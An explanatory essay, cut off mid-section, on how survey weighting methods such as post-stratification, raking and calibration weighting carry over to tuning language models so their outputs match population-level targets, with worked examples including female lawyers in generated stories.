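# Matching model outputs to population-level targets, with lessons from survey weighting

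## Survey weights, model outputs and population-level targets

Survey weighting is a family of methods for correcting differences between a sample and the population it came from. Each respondent gets a weight, a number that determines how much their answers count. The statistician chooses the weights so that the weighted totals agree with known facts about the population, such as the share of adults with a degree.

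A newer problem in AI is similar to survey weighting. A developer might want half the lawyers in a language model's stories to be women, or want its answers to an opinion question to split the way a country's adults do. These goals are population-level targets, which set a required share or average over many outputs rather than a requirement for each one. In both problems, someone has a collection with the wrong proportions and knows, or has decided, what the right ones are.

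### Why a sample differs from its population

The sample is the set of people who answered. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in their guide to *balance*, a weighting package from Meta, trace the gap between sample and population to several sources. The list from which surveyors draw names may leave people out (coverage error), chance affects who is drawn (sampling error), and the people who reply may differ from those who don't (nonresponse error). Of these, only sampling error shrinks as the sample grows.

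Sarig and colleagues use the 1936 *Literary Digest* poll as an example. The magazine polled 10 million people, heard back from about 2.4 million, and predicted a decisive win for Alfred Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with 62% of the vote. Sarig and colleagues cite research that attributes most of the error to nonresponse, because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more willing to return their answers. The usual explanation is that the magazine took names from its readers, telephone lists and club memberships, which under-represented poorer voters.

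Careful modern surveys have the same problem. Pew Research Center's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey Methodology* (2026) reports 5,511 completed interviews from 19,860 mailed invitations, a response rate of 30%, which is high by current standards. The cumulative rate for the Center's standing panel, which also counts people who declined to join and people who later dropped out, is 3%, according to Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026). Younger adults, people without a four-year degree and people who do not use the internet answer less often than others, as Pew's *Why and how we’re weighting surveys for past presidential vote* explains. The raw 2026 reference sample had 3,082 women and 2,362 men, according to Pew's *2026 National Public Opinion Reference Survey sample sizes and margins of error* (2026), although the numbers of women and men among American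 adults are close to equal.

Some of the imbalance is deliberate. Pew Research Center sent 9.5% of its invitations to neighbourhoods where at least three-quarters of residents are Hispanic and at least 65% have no more than a high-school education, although these neighbourhoods hold only 1.4% of American addresses. It did this to get enough interviews there to analyse. The first weighting step corrects for this oversampling. A household in such a neighbourhood was about seven times as likely to be invited as under a proportional draw, so it starts with a weight of about 0.15, compared with an average of 1.

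### What a weight does

The simplest correction for nonresponse is post-stratification, which gives everyone in a group the group's population share divided by its sample share:

$$w_g = \frac{\text{population share of group } g}{\text{sample share of group } g}$$

Take an invented survey of 1,000 adults about a proposed law, in a country where 40% of adults have a degree.

| | Respondents | Sample share | Population share | Weight | Support the law |
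|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | 600 | 60% | 40% | 0.67 | 70% |
| No degree | 400 | 40% | 60% | 1.50 | 40% |

If every respondent counts equally, support is 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 40 = 58%. The weighted mean multiplies each answer by its weight, adds the results and divides by the sum of the weights, which gives 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 40 = 52%. The weights average 1 (600 × 0.67 + 400 × 1.5 ≈ 1,000), so weighting shifts influence from the overrepresented group to the underrepresented one without changing the total.

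The calculation assumes that the 400 people without a degree who answered represent those who didn't. If the two groups differ in their view of the law, 52% is wrong too, and nothing in the table would show it. Song and Hong (2026), in *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data*, cite a simulation of Korean election polls in which weighting on region, sex and age alone barely reduced the systematic bias, because those variables explained too little of the vote.

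Real surveys use several variables at once. A margin is the distribution of one variable alone, such as the shares of women and men. A cell is one combination of categories, such as women with a degree. The shares of all the cells make up the joint distribution, which the margins do not determine. If half of the people in a population are women and 40% of the people have a degree, women with a degree could make up anything from 0% to 40% of the population.

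Statisticians can post-stratify on every cell when they have few variables and a big sample. Many variables leave some cells empty or nearly empty, so statisticians usually rake instead, adjusting the weights to one margin after another until all of them match. Pew Research Center rakes its reference survey to twelve sets of targets. Two are single demographic variables (age and race), nine are pairs of variables, such as education by race, and the last is turnout and candidate choice in the 2024 presidential election. A survey organisation therefore chooses which parts of the joint distribution to match to the population, and the rest depends on who responds.

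### A language model as a distribution over responses

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. The system picks one at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen pieces gives the probability of the complete response, so for each prompt $x$ the model defines a distribution $p(y \mid x)$ over all possible responses $y$. A user reads one draw from this distribution, and another user with the same prompt gets a separate draw.

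The base model is the model before the tuning under discussion, even if it was tuned earlier. In the lawyer experiment described below, the base model is Gemma-2-9B-IT, which its developers had already trained to follow instructions.

Preference tuning trains a model on people's judgements of which response is better. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters (also called annotators) judge a model's responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then adjust the language model so that its responses get high scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The reward model scores each response separately. Suppose answer A scores 1.0 and answer B scores 0.9. Without the penalty, the language model with the highest average score gives A every time, even if both are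 good answers and nearly as many people hold B as hold A.

Ordinary pretraining on text, by contrast, favours matching frequencies, as Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. If 30% of the writers who address a question give a certain answer, the model does best by giving that answer a probability of 30%. Sorensen and colleagues hypothesise that preference tuning, which lacks this property, can move a model away from the spread of opinion among the people who wrote its training text.

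### Targets that no single response can meet

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, gave the distinction between the two sorts of requirement a formal statement. They write a requirement as the desired average of some feature $\phi$ of the text:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\,[\phi(y)] = \bar{\mu}$$

Let one feature equal 1 when a text is about sports and 0 otherwise, and let another equal 1 when a text mentions a female character and 0 otherwise. Requiring the first to average 1.0 means that every text must be about sports, so a single text about gardening violates the requirement. Khalifa and colleagues call this a pointwise constraint. Requiring the second to average 0.5 is a distributional constraint. It applies to the distribution $p$ as a whole, so a single text drawn from $p$ can't show whether it is met. A story with a female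 character could come from a model that includes one in half of its stories, a tenth of them, or all of them. A story without one rules out only the last of these.

A batch of responses provides evidence about whether a model meets a population-level target, as a sample of voters does for an electorate. If a model meets a 50% target exactly, about 95% of 100-story batches will contain between 40 and 60 qualifying stories.

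Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, supply a real case. When Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote children's stories that opened by introducing a lawyer, 18% of them featured a female lawyer. Among practising attorneys in the United States the figure was 41% in 2024. The target they chose was neither of these but parity, and they scored each story −1 for a male protagonist, 0 for an ambiguous one and +1 for a female one, and asked for an average of zero for each profession. (A model that never revealed anyone's sex would also meet that target. An average constrains the average and nothing else, much as a margin leaves the cells free.)

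### Three kinds of pluralism

Many population-level targets concern opinions, and most recent work on these targets uses terms that Sorensen and colleagues introduced in 2024. They define three ways a model can be pluralistic, meaning able to represent people who disagree. A question from *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) shows how the three differ: should the city expand car-free streets? Suppose 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want expansion with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current access.

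An Overton-pluralistic model gives the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of views that a public finds acceptable at a given time.) The model's reply sets out all three positions, and every resident who asks can get the same reply.

A steerably pluralistic model answers faithfully from a perspective that someone specifies. For example, if it is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, its argument about car-free streets is based on what that priority implies.

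A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as the chosen population does. Each reply takes one position. If 50% of the population favours broad expansion, 30% favours exemptions and 20% favours the present arrangement, then of the replies in 1,000 separate conversations, about 500 will favour broad expansion, 300 exemptions and 200 the present arrangement.

Of these, only distributional pluralism is by definition a population-level target. A reader can check a single reply for coverage of the three positions or for faithfulness to a stated priority, but needs many replies to check whether positions appear in the right proportions. Some population-level targets are not forms of distributional pluralism, such as parity among fictional lawyers, which does not copy any population's answers.

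Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in each kind of pluralism. Overton pluralism requires long replies and someone to decide what is reasonable, and a bad decision produces false balance. Steering towards a broadly defined group can produce a stereotype of it. Distributional pluralism repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and for many open-ended questions nobody has measured the proportions. It also requires someone to specify the population. Whether a model should mirror a population at all is a separate dispute.

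The definitions have changed a little in use. Sorensen and colleagues consider an answer reasonable if there is suggestive evidence for it or if "significant swaths" of the population would agree with it. Shetty, Naseem and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment of LLMs*, restate the test as agreement by the majority. Taken literally, that could exclude a view held by one resident in five, the kind of view the original definition allows.

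Wu and Bodhwani reviewed work available up to October 14, 2026. Of 70 related works, they found 29 that pursued at least one of the three goals and measured success against actual human data. Some pursued more than one, which makes 38 entries: 4 for Overton, 16 for steerable and 18 for distributional pluralism. These counts come from one search with strict entry rules, so they are weak evidence about the field's overall balance. More usefully, Wu and Bodhwani also identify whose answers set the standard for each goal. For the 18 distributional entries, the standard was a country or region in 10 cases, a demographic subgroup in 5, and an undivided population in 3.

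That second question matters because errors in subgroups can cancel out in the total. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size, with 80% of the first and 20% of the second preferring option A. A model that reverses these figures still gives the correct overall figure of 50%. In survey terms, the margin matches while every cell is wrong. Anyone who claims that a model "matches public opinion" therefore has to specify the level at which it matches, such as the whole population or each subgroup.

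### Where weights can enter

Weights can enter a language model's development or use in at least three places, and they do a different job in each.

Survey weighting applies most directly to a model's outputs. A large batch of lawyer stories can serve as the sample. If 18% feature a woman and the target is 50%, post-stratification gives each of those stories a weight of 0.50 / 0.18 = 2.8 and every other story a weight of 0.50 / 0.82 = 0.61. A pollster could stop there, because the weighted total is the final result. But weighting a story after it is written doesn't help a user who asks for just one, so the developer has to change how likely the model is to write such stories. Khalifa and colleagues and Smith and colleagues both do this by further training.

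Developers can also weight the raters whose judgements train the model. Sorensen and colleagues describe choosing a "jury" of raters that represents a country or some other population, modelling each juror's scores separately, and combining them with an explicit rule. The rule might average the scores or use only the least satisfied juror's score. The jury doesn't have to be proportional, so an online community could give extra places to members who face the most harassment.

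Weighting raters to represent a population does not necessarily make a model's answers representative. Suppose 60% of raters approve only of answer A and 40% only of answer B, while the population splits 45% to 55%. Before weighting, A has the higher average score, and a model tuned hard on that score gives A nearly always. After weighting, B has the higher average score, and the model gives B nearly always. The weights make the raters' approval match the population's, but the model still does not give A 45% of the time and B 55% of the time.

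The remaining place is simulated respondents. Here a researcher writes many personas, descriptions of fictitious people, has a model answer a questionnaire as each of them, and treats the answers as a survey. The personas have a demographic make-up, and the researcher can weight it like any other. Song and Hong did so with a million persona records that the chip company NVIDIA released for South Korea, sorted into 204 cells by sex, age group and province. The weight for a cell is its official share divided by its share of the personas, the same formula as in the table above. The records were already close. Against the resident register for April 2026, no group built from those cells was off by more than 1.81 percentage points, and against the 2024 census of Korean nationals the limit was 0.56. (The register includes Koreans living abroad and the census does not, so even "the population" took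 some choosing.)

Matching demographics does not change what the model says when it answers as one of these people. Song and Hong call demographic agreement necessary but not sufficient for valid responses because, as the survey example shows, weights can only rebalance the answers each cell supplies. In a poll, those answers come from the real people in the cell who replied, but in a set of personas they are the model's guesses about such people. If the guesses for women in their twenties in Seoul are wrong, a correct weight carries the error into the total in proportion to that group's share of the population.

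## How raking works

Raking, also called iterative proportional fitting, post-stratifies on one variable at a time. A sample of 100 people and two variables is enough to show how the steps combine.

Suppose a sample of 100 respondents contains 40 women with a degree, 20 women without one, 20 men with a degree and 20 men without one. Women make up 60% of this sample, and so do people with a degree. In the population, 50% are women and 40% have a degree. The statistician knows these two margins but not the population share of each of the four cells, and so cannot post-stratify on the cells.

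### Two steps, repeated

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. The first step corrects the sex ratio. Sixty women have to count as 50, so each woman's weight becomes 50/60 = 0.83, and each man's becomes 50/40 = 1.25. The weighted number of women with a degree drops from 40 to 33.3, and the number of men with a degree rises from 20 to 25. Sex now matches its target, but 58.3% of the weighted sample has a degree.

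The next step starts from the new weights and corrects education. It multiplies the weight of everyone with a degree by 40/58.3 = 0.69 and the weight of everyone else by 60/41.7 = 1.44. Education now matches its target, but the share of women has fallen to 46.9%. This completes one cycle, which has reduced the error in the share of women from 10 points to 3.1. A second cycle reduces it to 0.1.

| | Women, degree | Women, no degree | Men, degree | Men, no degree | All women | All with degree |
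|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| Cycle 1, sex | 33.3 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 50 | 58.3 |
| Cycle 1, education | 22.9 | 24.0 | 17.1 | 36.0 | 46.9 | 40 |
| Cycle 2, sex | 24.4 | 25.6 | 16.1 | 33.9 | 50 | 40.5 |
| Cycle 2, education | 24.1 | 25.8 | 15.9 | 34.2 | 49.9 | 40 |
| Limit | 24.1 | 25.9 | 15.9 | 34.1 | 50 | 40 |

Dividing the last row by the first gives the final weights: 0.60 for a woman with a degree, 1.29 for a woman without one, 0.79 for a man with a degree and 1.71 for a man without one.

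In practice, practitioners stop the cycle before it reaches its limit. Meta's *balance* package stops when the largest gap between a weighted share and its target falls below a set tolerance, when the weights stop changing, or after a fixed number of rounds. Sarig and colleagues warn that the order of the variables can leave some of them under-corrected. The order doesn't change the limit, but it matters when raking stops early, because only the last variable adjusted then matches its target exactly.

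### What raking keeps from the sample

Raking put the share of women with a degree at 24.1%. This figure depends on the odds ratio in the sample, because the two targets alone do not fix it.

Among the women in the sample, the odds of having a degree are 40 to 20, or 2. Among the men they are 20 to 20, or 1. The odds ratio is 2 divided by 1, which is the same as multiplying the table's diagonals and dividing:

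$$\frac{40 \times 20}{20 \times 20} = 2$$

A raking step multiplies the weights of everyone in a category by the same number. If it multiplies all the women's weights by 0.83, that factor appears once in the numerator of the odds ratio and once in the denominator, so it cancels. The odds ratio therefore stays the same at every step, and at convergence it is still 24.1 × 34.1 / (25.9 × 15.9) ≈ 2. Raking changes the margins but keeps the sample's association between the variables.

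If the odds ratio in the population is also 2, the raked table matches the population's table exactly. If men and women in the population are equally likely to have a degree, the true cells are 20, 30, 20 and 30, and the raked table has 24.1 in a cell that should be 20. Si and Zhou (2019), in *Bayes-raking*, point out that the associations raking retains from the sample include chance variation, so in a small survey they can differ noticeably from the population's.

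Such an error matters for some survey questions and not for others. Suppose women are 10 points more likely than men to support a law, and people with a degree are 30 points more likely than people without one, whatever their sex. Overall support then depends only on the shares of women and degree-holders, so the raked estimate is correct even though the cells are wrong. Suppose instead that 80% of women with a degree support the law and 40% of everyone else does. The unweighted estimate is 56% and the raked estimate is 49.6%. If sex and education are unrelated in the population, the true figure is 48%, so raking reduces the error from 8 points to 1.6.

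Raking on separate margins can also bring a sample close to the population on combinations of variables if the sample's associations between them are accurate enough, but the method doesn't guarantee this. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, raked a Twitter survey of married women on age, education, state and decade of marriage, each as a separate margin. The weighted sample also came close to the American population on combinations of education and decade of marriage, which were not raking targets.

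### The nearest table with the right margins

Raking looks like a rule of thumb, but a theorem stands behind it: among all distributions with the required margins, raking finds the one closest to the sample. Closeness here means KL divergence, which for a new distribution $q$ and a starting distribution $p$ is

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_c q_c \ln \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

where $c$ runs over the cells. The ratio $q_c/p_c$ is the weight of cell $c$, so the divergence is the average logarithm of the weights, taken over the weighted table. It is zero only when every weight is 1.

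With two variables of two categories each, one can check the theorem by hand. Every table that meets both targets has the form $x$, $50-x$, $40-x$, $10+x$, where $x$ is the number of women with a degree. At $x = 20$ the divergence from the sample is 0.105, and at $x = 30$ it is 0.122. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{x\,(10+x)}{(50-x)(40-x)} = \frac{40 \times 20}{20 \times 20} = 2$$

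which holds at $x = 24.1$, where the divergence is 0.090. The condition for being closest turns out to be the condition that the odds ratio stays at 2.

For larger tables, the argument has to consider the individual steps. Each step is a projection, meaning that it moves to the nearest point in some set. In the step that corrects sex, the divergence between the old table and any new one is the sum of two amounts, one for the change in the sex margin and one for changes in the mix of education within each sex. The first amount is fixed by the target. The second is zero, its minimum, because the step multiplies all women by one factor and all men by another, which leaves the mix within each sex unchanged. So no table with the right share of women is closer to the old one than the table this step produces.

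That a chain of nearest points should end at the nearest point overall is less obvious. Let $q$ be any table that meets both targets, and let a step multiply women by $a$ and men by $b$. Because half of $q$ is women, the step reduces the divergence of $q$ from the current table by

$$0.5 \ln a + 0.5 \ln b$$

Nothing in this expression depends on which $q$ we picked. Every table that meets the targets gets closer by the same amount, so their ranking never changes, and the one nearest to the sample at the start is still nearest at the end. But at the end the current table itself meets the targets, and its divergence from itself is zero. It must be the nearest one. (In the example, the first cycle covers 0.088 of the total 0.090.)

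A respondent's final weight is the product of all the factors applied during raking. Multiplying together the factors for each category leaves one per category: 0.89 for women, 1.17 for men, 0.68 for a degree and 1.45 for no degree. A man without a degree gets a weight of 1.17 × 1.45, or about 1.7. Pew Research Center uses twelve sets of targets, so a respondent's raked weight, before any capping, is the starting weight times twelve such factors. The example here has four cells and four factors, but ten variables with five categories each have almost ten million cells and only 50 factors.

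### From telephone traffic to a general proof

Researchers in several fields invented the method independently. Brossard and Leuridan (2019), in *Iterated proportional fitting procedure and infinite products of stochastic matrices*, trace it to 1937, when Kruithof used it to estimate telephone traffic between exchanges. He knew the total calls leaving and entering each exchange and needed the number of calls between each pair.

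W. Edwards Deming and Frederick Stephan brought raking to survey statistics in 1940, but wrongly claimed that the cycle minimises the chi-square distance, which adds up the squared change in each cell divided by the cell's original count. According to Albertus and Berthet's *Auxiliary information* (2018), Stephan noticed the error two years later and, in *An Iterative Method of Adjusting Sample Frequency Tables* (1942), published a modified procedure that does minimise this distance. The mistake is understandable because the two solutions can be close. In the table above, the chi-square solution has 22.9 women with a degree, while raking has 24.1.

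In 1968, Ireland and Kullback identified KL divergence as the quantity that raking minimises. Albertus and Berthet credit them with a rigorous justification, but Brossard and Leuridan call their proof incomplete. Csiszár proved the general result in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems* (1975), treating KL divergence as a counterpart of squared distance and raking as a sequence of projections. His theorem covers any finite set of linear requirements on a finite set of outcomes, as long as some distribution meets them all without giving positive probability to an outcome that started with zero. With some patterns of empty cells, no such distribution exists and raking never converges.

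Csiszár's version handles linear requirements, which fix an average, so it applies to more than tables of counts. A margin is one such requirement, because it is the average of a yes-or-no feature. Dykstra (1985), in *An Iterative Procedure for Obtaining I-Projections onto the Intersection of Convex Sets*, proposed a procedure for a wider class of requirements, including inequalities such as "at least 40% women".

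### Calibration weighting as the general problem

Why KL divergence, though? Deming and Stephan had wanted something else, and other measures of closeness are just as easy to write down. Deville and Särndal (1990), in *Calibration Estimators and Generalized Raking Techniques in Survey Sampling*, an early version of their standard paper of 1992, made the measure a choice. Calibration weighting, as they called it, looks for weights as close as possible to the starting weights that reproduce known population totals. (This has nothing to do with whether a forecaster's stated probabilities are accurate, which also goes by the name of calibration.)

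Respondent $k$ has a starting weight $d_k$, usually one divided by their chance of selection, and a list of characteristics $x_k$ whose population totals $X$ the statistician knows. The problem is to choose the weights $w_k$ that

$$\text{minimise } \sum_k d_k\, G\!\left(\frac{w_k}{d_k}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k w_k x_k = X$$

The function $G$ is the price of moving a weight. It is zero when the weight stays where it was and rises ever more steeply on either side. Sautory, in *Calibration Techniques*, a note from the French statistical institute INSEE, gives the solution in its most readable form:

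$$w_k = d_k\, F(x_k^{\top}\lambda)$$

Here $\lambda$ holds one number for each known total, and $F$ is the inverse of the derivative of $G$. In the worked table, $x_k^{\top}\lambda$ is a number for the respondent's sex plus a number for their education. The choice of $G$ determines the function $F$ that is applied to this sum.

Raking corresponds to $G(r) = r \ln r - r + 1$, where $r$ is the new weight divided by the old one. This makes $F$ the exponential function, which turns a sum of terms into a product of factors. The chi-square distance, $G(r) = (r-1)^2/2$, gives $F(u) = 1 + u$, so the categories add to a weight instead of multiplying it. A third method caps the linear formula at chosen limits, and a fourth replaces it with an S-shaped curve that flattens out near those limits. The table shows the weights from three of these methods, using the same sample and targets as before.

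| | Woman, degree | Woman, no degree | Man, degree | Man, no degree | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raking | 0.60 | 1.29 | 0.79 | 1.71 | 2.0 |
| Linear | 0.57 | 1.36 | 0.86 | 1.64 | 1.6 |
| Linear, limits 0.5 and 1.6 | 0.55 | 1.40 | 0.90 | 1.60 | 1.4 |

All three match both margins exactly. Only raking keeps the sample's odds ratio.

The linear method and raking give more different weights when the targets are harder to meet. If the population had only 20% women and 20% degree-holders, the linear method would give each woman with a degree a weight of −0.14, so her support for a law would lower the estimate of support. Raking would give her a weight of 0.15, and its weights can't be negative because an exponential is never negative. For that reason, *Scalable and Efficient Multiple Imputation for Case-Cohort Studies via Influence Function-Based Supersampling* (2025) uses the raking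 distance, under the name exponential tilting. However, raking's largest weight for these targets is 3.3, against 2.7 for the linear method, and Sautory notes that raking's largest weights are generally higher. Deville and Särndal considered very large weights as undesirable as negative ones.

Limits on the weights prevent both, provided some set of weights can meet the targets within those limits. With a floor of 0.5, the 60 women in the sample would count as at least 30, so no set of weights could bring them down to 20. INSEE meets this problem in its annual survey of about 160,000 companies. It starts by requiring every weight to stay between half and twice its starting value, widens the limits where the calculation fails, and merges industries if that isn't enough.

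Deville and Särndal proved that in large samples all of these methods give estimates with the same variance, and their simulations agreed. They concluded that the choice might well depend on the range of the weights. The estimates are also close in the invented poll where only women with a degree stood out, at 49.6% with raking and 49.1% with the linear method. But the proof assumes a random sample without nonresponse, whose totals come closer to the population's as it grows. Nonresponse leaves a gap that does not shrink, and the choice of $G$ then amounts to an assumption about who answers. Sautory explains that going straight from raw responses to calibrated weights works if the chance of responding follows a model that fits the chosen function. For raking, that chance has to be a product of one factor per category. Raking therefore removes the nonresponse bias exactly if people with a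 degree are twice as likely to respond as people without one among both men and women, but not if they are three times as likely among women and equally likely among men.

### When full cells are better, and when they are impossible

Post-stratification on full cells sets each cell's weight separately, so it doesn't need such a product rule. The choice of distance function doesn't matter either, because all of Deville and Särndal's distance functions give the post-stratification weight when every respondent belongs to exactly one group with a known total. Statisticians prefer full post-stratification when they know every cell's population count and no cell in the sample is empty or very small, because it uses all the available information.

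Those conditions are often not met. The age distribution may come from one government file and occupations from another, with no count of the combinations. The targets may also come from a survey, as in Deville and Särndal's example of the French employment survey, whose sample of about 130,000 people gave excellent figures for each margin but only modestly precise ones for the cells.

Most often, the sample is too small to fill every cell. *Multilevel calibration weighting for survey data* (Ben-Michael, Feller and Hartman, 2021) uses a Pew poll of 2,062 people from October 2016 and eight variables that might matter for the vote, which form 12,347 combinations. The cells with at least one respondent covered less than a quarter of the population, and for the rest the formula divides by zero. Merging cells removes the zeros but also discards distinctions that may have been the reason for using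 the variables.

One compromise is to match every margin exactly and the combinations approximately, as Ben-Michael and colleagues do, with tighter limits on pairs of variables than on larger combinations. Similarly, in a 2014 survey of young adults, INSEE matched age and sex exactly but matched administrative figures on students and benefits only approximately, partly because those figures were based on slightly different definitions from the survey's. Another option is to rake to the pairs that seem to matter most, as Pew does with education by race, which amounts to full post-stratification on those pairs.

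Deville and Särndal found that raking to margins works nearly as well as weighting to full cells when the variables affect the answers separately. They found that the difference comes from interactions, as when only women with a degree favoured the law. A statistician who suspects that a group like this exists should make it a target.

### The people who did not answer

All of these methods assume, as simple post-stratification does, that within a cell those who took part resemble those who did not. Ben-Michael and colleagues write this as an equation in which, for every cell, the expected average among respondents equals the average among everyone in the cell. Statisticians say that the answers are "missing at random" within cells, meaning that response may depend heavily on sex and education, but among people of the same sex and education it must not depend on the answer.

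Every cell must also have some chance of appearing in the sample, because weighting cannot represent people the survey could never reach.

Suppose the assumption fails for women without a degree, and 40% of those who responded support the law but only 30% of all such women do. This group makes up 25.9% of the raked table, so the estimate is 2.6 points too high. Both margins still match their targets, and reweighting by sex and education can't remove the error, because that reweighting scales the weights of everyone in a cell by the same factor.

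In the Twitter survey, 46% of the 4,364 respondents had kept their surname on marrying. Raking lowered the estimate for the United States to 26%. Giordano and colleagues also tried multilevel regression and post-stratification, which predicts the answer for each cell with a statistical model and then averages the predictions by population share, and got 29%. The two estimates are fairly close, but their agreement isn't evidence that respondents resemble other women of the same age, education, state and decade of marriage, because both methods assume this. Women who answer a survey about surnames on Twitter may care more about keeping theirs. The 20-point correction shows that the measured differences between the sample and the population were large, but it doesn't show how large the unmeasured ones are.

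Finer cells make the assumption easier to believe, because people who share six characteristics differ less than people who share two, but they also leave fewer respondents in each cell. The assumption can also hold for one question in a survey and fail for another. A survey organisation normally applies one set of weights to every question, and calculates those weights without using the answers. If people who distrust pollsters hang up, the same weights can be right for a question about car ownership and badly wrong for one about trust.

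## The same calculation applied to a generative model

When a developer asks a language model for a thousand stories, the batch is a random sample of what the model writes, so there is none of the nonresponse that can bias polls. The arithmetic of raking still applies, because Csiszár's theorem requires only a finite set of outcomes and constraints that fix averages. A length limit makes the number of possible texts finite, though vastly larger than the number of cells in any survey.

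### The nearest model that meets the targets

For a given prompt, let $p_0(y)$ be the probability that the base model gives to text $y$, let $\phi(y)$ be a list of features of the text, and let $\bar\mu$ be the list of targets. The problem is to find the distribution $p$ that solves

$$\text{minimise } D(p \,\|\, p_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[\phi(y)] = \bar\mu$$

Khalifa and colleagues formulated the problem this way for language models in 2020. Smith and colleagues gave it its current form in 2025 and also applied it to image and protein generators.

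To solve it, attach one multiplier to each target, collected in $\lambda$, and another to the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p(y)$ to zero makes $\ln(p(y)/p_0(y))$ equal to $\lambda \cdot \phi(y)$ plus a constant, so

$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\, e^{\lambda \cdot \phi(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda \cdot \phi(y)}\right]$$

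This is an exponential tilt: the base distribution, multiplied by the exponential of a weighted sum of features and rescaled to total 1.

A zero derivative doesn't yet prove that the tilt is the nearest distribution. Take any other distribution $q$ that meets the targets. The logarithm of $p/p_0$ depends on a text only through its features, and the targets fix the averages of those features, so this logarithm has the same average under $q$ as under $p$. It follows that

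$$D(q \,\|\, p_0) = D(q \,\|\, p) + D(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The last term is the same for every $q$, and the term before it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$. Every other $q$ is therefore further from the base model than the tilt.

That leaves the coefficients, which are the values of $\lambda$ that maximise

$$\lambda \cdot \bar\mu - \ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_0}\!\left[e^{\lambda \cdot \phi(y)}\right]$$

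The slope of this function in each direction is the target minus the tilted average, so the function is flat exactly where the tilt meets the targets. It is also concave, so any local maximum is the global maximum. Nobody can sum over every possible text, so Smith and colleagues draw a large batch from the base model and average over that. The problem then becomes calibration weighting with the raking distance, where every text in the batch starts with a weight of 1. If the features are the categories of several survey variables, raking is one way to maximize the function. Each step sets the coefficients of one variable to their best values and keeps the other coefficients fixed.

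| Survey | Generative model |
|---|---|
| Respondent $k$ | Text $y$ |
| Starting weight $d_k$ | Base probability $p_0(y)$ |
| Characteristics $x_k$ | Features $\phi(y)$ |
| Known population totals $X$ | Targets $\bar\mu$ |
| Coefficients $\lambda$ | Tilt coefficients $\lambda$ |
| Final weight divided by starting weight | $p(y)/p_0(y)$ |
| Category with no respondents | Feature that no text in the batch has |

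The last row shows how the calculation can fail. If no story in the batch features a woman, no set of weights can bring the share of stories with a woman to 50%. A target of exactly 100% is a milder case. As the coefficient grows without limit, the tilt approaches a filter that keeps only the qualifying texts, in their base proportions.

Deville and Särndal let the statistician choose among several distances, and Smith and colleagues say they chose KL divergence because it is tractable for several classes of model. The linear method would be risky here anyway, because it can produce negative weights, which would mean negative probabilities.

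### Half the lawyers

With a single yes-or-no feature, the coefficient has a simple formula. If the base model's share is $m$ and the target is $\bar\mu$, then

$$\lambda = \ln \frac{\bar\mu\,(1-m)}{(1-\bar\mu)\,m}$$

which is the logarithm of an odds ratio, the target's odds over the base model's odds. Gemma-2-9B-IT wrote a woman in 18% of its lawyer stories. Treat all the others as stories about men, and set the target at 50%. The coefficient is $\ln(0.82/0.18) = \ln 4.56$, or about 1.52.

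Before rescaling, each story about a woman has a weight of 4.56 and every other story has a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.18 × 4.56 + 0.82 = 1.64. Dividing each weight by this average gives final weights of 2.78 and 0.61, the same as post-stratification gave.

On the −1, 0, +1 scale that Smith and colleagues used, a man and a woman are two units apart, so the coefficient halves to 0.76 if there are no ambiguous stories. If there are some, their share changes too, although nobody set a target for it. Suppose the base model makes 18% of lawyers women, 72% men and 10% ambiguous. An average of zero then requires a coefficient of 0.69, and the shares become 44%, 44% and 12%.

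Raking keeps the sample's odds ratios, and the tilt similarly keeps all relative probabilities among the stories about women. Suppose 60% of the women lawyers in the base model's stories have children, against 20% of the men. The tilt changes neither figure, but it raises the share of all lawyer stories that mention children from 27% to 40%. Keeping such associations makes sense in a survey because the sample is evidence about the population, but a base model's associations are evidence about its training. Khalifa and colleagues stay close to the base model because its text is fluent. A developer who objects to the link between women and children has to set a target for it as well.

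### Two losses for training

The tilt determines how often each story should appear, but a language model can't sample from it directly, because it writes piece by piece and the lawyer's sex may not emerge until the third sentence. One exact method is to generate complete drafts, keep every story about a woman and a random 22% of the others, and discard the rest. This takes an average of 2.8 drafts per story delivered. Training the model to match the tilt does the extra work once, in advance.

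Smith and colleagues offer two losses (a loss is the quantity that training reduces). The one they call "relax" replaces the strict requirement with a penalty:

$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{p}[\phi(y)] - \bar\mu \right\|^2 + \rho\, D(p \,\|\, p_0)$$

The distribution that minimises this is also an exponential tilt, but it doesn't fully reach the target, because its coefficient equals the remaining gap times $2/\rho$ and would be zero if the gap closed. In the lawyer example, women make up 43.7% with a $\rho$ of 0.1 and 49.3% with a $\rho$ of 0.01. Survey statisticians make a similar trade-off when they match some totals only approximately. Because a batch of stories can miss the target by chance, Smith and colleagues subtract an estimate of this noise from the squared gap.

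The "reward" loss takes the coefficients from a batch of base-model texts first, and then trains the model towards the tilt they define:

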